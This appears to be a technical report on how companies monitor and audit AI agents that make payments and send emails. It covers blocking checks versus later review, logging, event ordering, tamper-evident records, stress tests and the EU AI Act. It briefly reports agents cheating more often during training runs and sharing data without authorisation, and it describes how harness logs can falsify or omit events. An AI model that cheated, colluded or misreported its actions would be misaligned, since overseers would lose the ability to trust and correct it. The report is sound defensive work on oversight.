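| Payment held for an hour, made only in office hours | 1 hour | 40 minutes | Review during the hold |
| Deletion of a storage volume with a 48-hour delay | 48 hours | 64 hours | Blocking, unless someone is on call at weekends |
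| Edit to a draft, with backups kept for 30 days where the agent can't reach them | 30 days | 64 hours | Later review |

The slowest times here assume that the monitor is working, so the held payment should fail closed if it isn't.

### What only later review can find

Many actions need both kinds of check, because a later review can find things that a blocking check cannot. Reviewers have a fuller record and can use a slower, more capable model without keeping anyone waiting, or save money by reading only a sample of the transcripts. They can also recheck old records once they know what to look for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs using methods it had improved with what it had just learned.

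Those reviews found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed at about the same rate but had become more serious, with more cases of agents sharing data they shouldn't have. A blocking check on one action could not have shown either trend. Similarly, Schneider points out that some rules concern a whole set of runs, such as a rule that secret information must not affect what a program does. Nobody can judge such a rule from one run, so a monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce exactly that rule.

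Some harm also builds up too slowly for any one action to look wrong. Suppose the accounts agent overpays each invoice by \$2, and the blocking check allows small differences because of currency conversion. At 300 payments a day, the company loses \$600 a day. If it can tolerate losing \$5,000, it has a little over eight days to notice and react. A review of the week's totals, followed by a day to correct the agent, would be just in time. Checking each payment faster would not help, because every payment would pass.

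## How can an auditor tell whether the checks came in time?

A company can truthfully say that it monitors all its agent's actions even if no check has ever finished before a payment went out. In the supplier example, the transcript monitor reads every payment, but only half an hour after the bank has accepted it. An auditor therefore has to ask for a more specific claim about whether checks finish before the actions they cover.

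In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proposes defining a claim before anyone looks at the records. The claim must name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For the accounts agent, it might read: "For every supplier payment in March, the approval service recorded its approval of the same amount and account before the bank accepted the payment."

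The records may support or contradict a claim that every payment in a month was approved before it went out. If they can't settle it either way, the auditor names the missing record. One payment that went out without a matching approval contradicts the claim, but supporting it takes evidence about every payment that month.

### What to record for each effect

An auditor needs seven entries for each effect, joined by one identifier.

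| Entry | Content for the supplier payment | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The tool, amount and account that the agent requested, and the time | The gate that receives the request |
| Content checked | The exact request and the version of the supplier file, or digests of both | The checker |
| Verdict | Yes or no, the policy version and the time | The checker |
| Dispatch | A digest of the request that left the company, and the time | The gate |
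| Commit | The bank's reference number and time of acceptance | The bank |
| Response | The bank's reply, and what the harness told the agent | The gate and the harness |
| Reversal | Any recall or refund, who ordered it and when it took effect | The bank |

Published guidance covers only part of this list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the policy decision, the approval status and the agent's permissions at the time of the call. Neither includes the time when an effect commits. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent authorization requires a record of the requested action but not of details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing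 whether the bank used the approved account number.

Call identifiers can also be unreliable when they come from the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that when a harness retries a model's reply, the new reply may reuse the abandoned reply's call identifiers, and that weaker models sometimes send blank or duplicate identifiers. It treats two results under one identifier as a fault, because nobody can tell which call each result belongs to. Having the gate assign the identifier and number the attempts under it is safer, because a retry then appears as a second attempt at the same payment.

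### Clocks that disagree

In an example Zhao constructed, a company requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. The authorization server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, at 10:02:15, but the two times come from different clocks. If each clock can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ seconds, the timestamps establish the order only when they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. If both clocks were accurate to within one second, the approval came first. If each could be wrong by three seconds, the email might have left two seconds before the approval.

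Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. Event $a$ happened before event $b$ if one of these holds:

- Both took place in the same process, and $a$ came first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

If no chain connects two events, this definition doesn't put either one first. Lamport therefore calls it a partial order.

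A company can design its system so that such a chain exists. Suppose the approval service signs a permit for each email, and the mail gateway delivers an email only if it receives the permit, which it then records. The gateway cannot have received the permit before the service issued it, so the approval came before the delivery, even if the timestamps show otherwise. Zhao recommends this check at the gateway for the company in the example.

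Lamport also describes logical clocks, which are counters. Each program raises its counter at every event and attaches the number to every message, and the receiving program moves its own counter past that number. If $a$ happened before $b$, then $a$ has the lower number. But a lower number for $a$ doesn't show that $a$ happened before $b$, because unconnected events also have numbers. An auditor therefore can't establish the order just by sorting the log.

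It is simpler to have one component record both the verdict and the sending of the request. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service, separate from the agent's machine, that adds every decision about a tool call to a single numbered log, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. If the gate also adds an entry to this log before it sends each request, an auditor can use the numbers to tell the order in which the verdict and the sending occurred.

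### Commits that nobody at the company can see

The company knows only when it sent the payment request and when the bank's reply arrived, and the bank committed the payment between those two times. A verdict that came before the request was sent therefore came before the commit, and one that came after the reply was certainly late.

If a check finishes after the payment is sent but before the bank's reply arrives, the auditor can't be sure it came in time. Suppose the gate sends the payment at second 21, a parallel check finishes at 22.5 and the bank's reply arrives at 23. The company's own records don't show whether the check finished in time. The bank's timestamp might, if its clock and the company's agree closely enough. An auditor who can't get that timestamp should count the payment as undecidable and report the number of such cases, because leaving them out would make the system look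 better than the evidence supports.

If the reply never arrives, there is no upper limit on the time of the commit until the bank reports the outcome.

### Who wrote the log?

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, so it is the operator's own account of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

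The usual protection for a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification every time, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. A hash chain also needs a copy of its latest digest kept where the operator can't change it. Otherwise, according to *aiAuthZ*, someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log undetected.

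A hash chain also does not show that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that can reveal whether anyone has altered or reordered its entries, but states that the system does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Gaps also occur without bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs, the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, were missing tool calls that the model had made, because the harness rejected certain replies and logged neither the replies nor the rejections.

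Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, the most reliable model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Comparison with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger, outside the harness's control, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The alterations changed the record's contents but not its timestamps, so the test provides no direct evidence about whether this method can detect a false order of events.

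For payments, the second record is the bank statement. An auditor should start from the statement and look for each payment in the gate's log, because a payment that bypassed the gate would not appear in a sample drawn from that log. The auditor should then check the log for payments that the bank never made. A mismatch still needs investigation. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

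### Four measures on ten actions

With reliable records, an auditor can calculate four measures:

- the share of irreversible effects that had a verdict before they committed
- the share of verdicts that covered exactly what the system then executed
- the delay from proposal to verdict, including the longest delays
- the share of alerts that somebody acted on within the reversal window

The table shows an invented log of ten effects. Times count from the agent's proposal.

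| Effect | Time in which the company can undo it | Commit | Verdict | Executed as checked? | Response to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment | None | 3 s | 2 s | Yes | |
| 2. Payment | None | 4 s | 2 s | No, different account | |
| 3. Payment | None | 4 s | 3 s | Yes | |
| 4. Email to a supplier | None | 2 s | 1 s | Yes | |
| 5. Email to a customer | None | 1 s | 40 min | Yes | Correction sent after 1 hour |
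| 6. Email with an attachment | None | 1 s | Never | | |
| 7. Ledger edit | 30 days | 1 s | 30 min | Yes | Restored after 2 hours |
| 8. Calendar deletion | 30 days | 1 s | 25 min | Yes | |
| 9. Storage volume deletion | 48 hours | 1 s | 35 min | Yes | Recovery attempted after 64 hours |
| 10. Edit to a draft | 30 days | 1 s | 20 min | Yes | |

Six effects are irreversible, and four of those (67%) had a verdict before they committed. Nine effects have a verdict, and eight of the nine verdicts (89%) matched what the system executed. Neither figure shows how many irreversible effects passed both tests. Let $I$ be the set of irreversible effects, $v_i$ and $c_i$ the times of verdict and commit for effect $i$, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the content checked and the content executed. The combined share is

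$$\frac{|\{i \in I : v_i < c_i \text{ and } x_i = y_i\}|}{|I|}.$$

Only effects 1, 3 and 4 qualify, so the result is 3 of 6, or 50%.

The longest delay and the number of missing verdicts, reported separately for blocking checks and later reviews, are more useful than a median or average delay. For the irreversible effects, one verdict took 40 minutes and another never came, but the median delay is still 2.5 seconds if the missing verdict counts as the longest delay. An average would have to leave the missing verdict out.

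The company acted on only one of the three alerts, the one about the ledger, within the reversal window. Nobody could undo the customer email, and the storage volume was already gone when somebody responded.

A company could describe the same log by saying that it recorded all ten actions and reviewed nine of them. Both statements are true.

These measures are also easy to improve without making the agent safer. If the company relabelled the two unchecked or late emails as reversible, its first measure would rise to 100%, so the auditor has to review the labels too. Responses to alerts may appear faster if the monitor raises fewer of them. The table also omits actions that the gate refused, so an auditor can't use it to count false alarms.

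### Testing the checks on purpose

A log shows only how the checks performed under the conditions that arose. If the monitor never crashed in March, the March log doesn't show whether payments would stop if it crashed. An auditor can deliberately create the missing conditions in a copy of the system, using a test bank that moves no money.

| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Delay the monitor past its time limit, or shut it down | No payment that needs a verdict goes out |
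| Reject a payment during an approval pause while other actions are pending | The rejected payment never goes out, and neither does anything else that still needs approval |
| Withdraw an approval after the check but before the commit | The payment does not go out, unless the company has disclosed a short period in which a withdrawal comes too late |
| Repeat a request, then submit two separate invoices for the same amount | The repeated request leads to one payment and the separate invoices to two |
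| Try to reach the test bank from every tool without going through the gate | The bank receives nothing |
| Submit ordinary payments with valid approvals | All of them go out within the agreed time |

An auditor should record what reached the test bank, because a harness may report a command as aborted even though it finished. Khan tested stop controls this way, deciding in advance what would count as a violation and varying only the control under test. Khan also required each verdict to be the same in at least three separate environments.

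An auditor can check that a test is able to fail by switching off the mechanism it covers. If a test of the payment gate still passes with the gate off, it isn't testing the gate. Zhang and colleagues removed six of EffectMatch's mechanisms one at a time and ran the system 20 times without each one. Each removal produced the failure that the mechanism was meant to prevent.

The ordinary payments in the last row matter because a system that refuses everything would pass most of the other tests. A single overall score may not reveal this. Zhao reports results from CatchBench, a benchmark for identifying agents with more permissions than their task needs. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, a combination of five rules scored 0.654, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. An auditor should therefore separately report the share of bad actions stopped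 and the share of valid ones completed.

Zhao suggests testing the audit as well, by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often the auditor reaches the right verdict, which can be "undecidable". Zhao has not run this test.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the gate stops every bad payment in 500 trials. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{500}$. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit solves

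$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.74\%.$$

A one-sided 95% limit uses 0.05 instead and gives about 0.60%. Either is acceptable if the auditor says which it is.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% |

A rate of 0.74% may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that proposed 100 bad payments a year would get fewer than one through on average, but an agent that proposed 100 a day would get about 270 through a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 37,000 trials without a failure. Small tests can miss rare faults. Khan notes that a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has a 4.8% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The outside ledger raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 4.3%.

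The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will face. In Khan's random workflows, every action in the same step as an approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. Someone who had tested only the later-step actions would have calculated an upper limit of 1.1% for the failure rate. More trials of those actions would have lowered the limit without revealing the fault.

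If the software behaves the same way each time, an auditor learns little more from running the same test 500 times than from running it once. The auditor learns more by varying the delay, the tool, the order of the actions and the point at which approval is withdrawn. The results apply only to the version tested, so the auditor needs new tests after an update to the harness or the payment tool.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, for example, reports passing tests for the central rule of 22 of the catalogue's 30 design decisions. When its author applied the full checklist to the same harness, 11 items held, 14 failed in at least one respect and 5 went untested.

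To rule out failures caused by an adversary, the auditor has to examine whether the design allows the fault at all, for example whether the bank can accept a payment without a valid permit. Clean trials can't establish a failure rate against an adversary, however many are run, because the adversary can choose a timing that random trials never produced.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, or connected with regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but a similar agent in one of the listed areas could be.

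The European Commission's *Article 12*, the Act's rule on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and monitor its operation. The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It does not require any other system to log when a check finished or when an action took effect.

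Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months may be too short, since the security breaches that Farhang and Grossklags studied took 198 days on average to discover. Keeping logs longer also means storing personal data longer. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by erasing the content of old entries but keeping their digests, so that the record of each decision remains verifiable.

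The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, as appropriate and proportionate, stop it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse its output. The Act does not specify whether an action already on its way may still take effect after someone presses the button, which Khan's fourth clause would forbid. A system with a payment still going out is arguably not in a safe state, but the text leaves this open. Separately, a deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use.

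These Articles do set an order in two situations, both involving biometrics. The first rule requires a blocking check, so a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second rule allows a later check. When police use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the linked personal data, which is a partial remedy.

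For all other high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. This flexibility is arguably reasonable, because the same Articles cover systems that only produce a score or a recommendation and have no payment to hold back. As a result, a company could keep every log that Article 12 requires even if all its verdicts came after the commit point.

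These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for systems connected with products covered by Annex I.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
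|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems connected with products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

More detailed rules may come from technical standards. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on applying these Articles. In the meantime, a buyer who needs blocking checks can use the contract to specify the order of checks and actions, name the records that would show it, and secure the right to run the tests.
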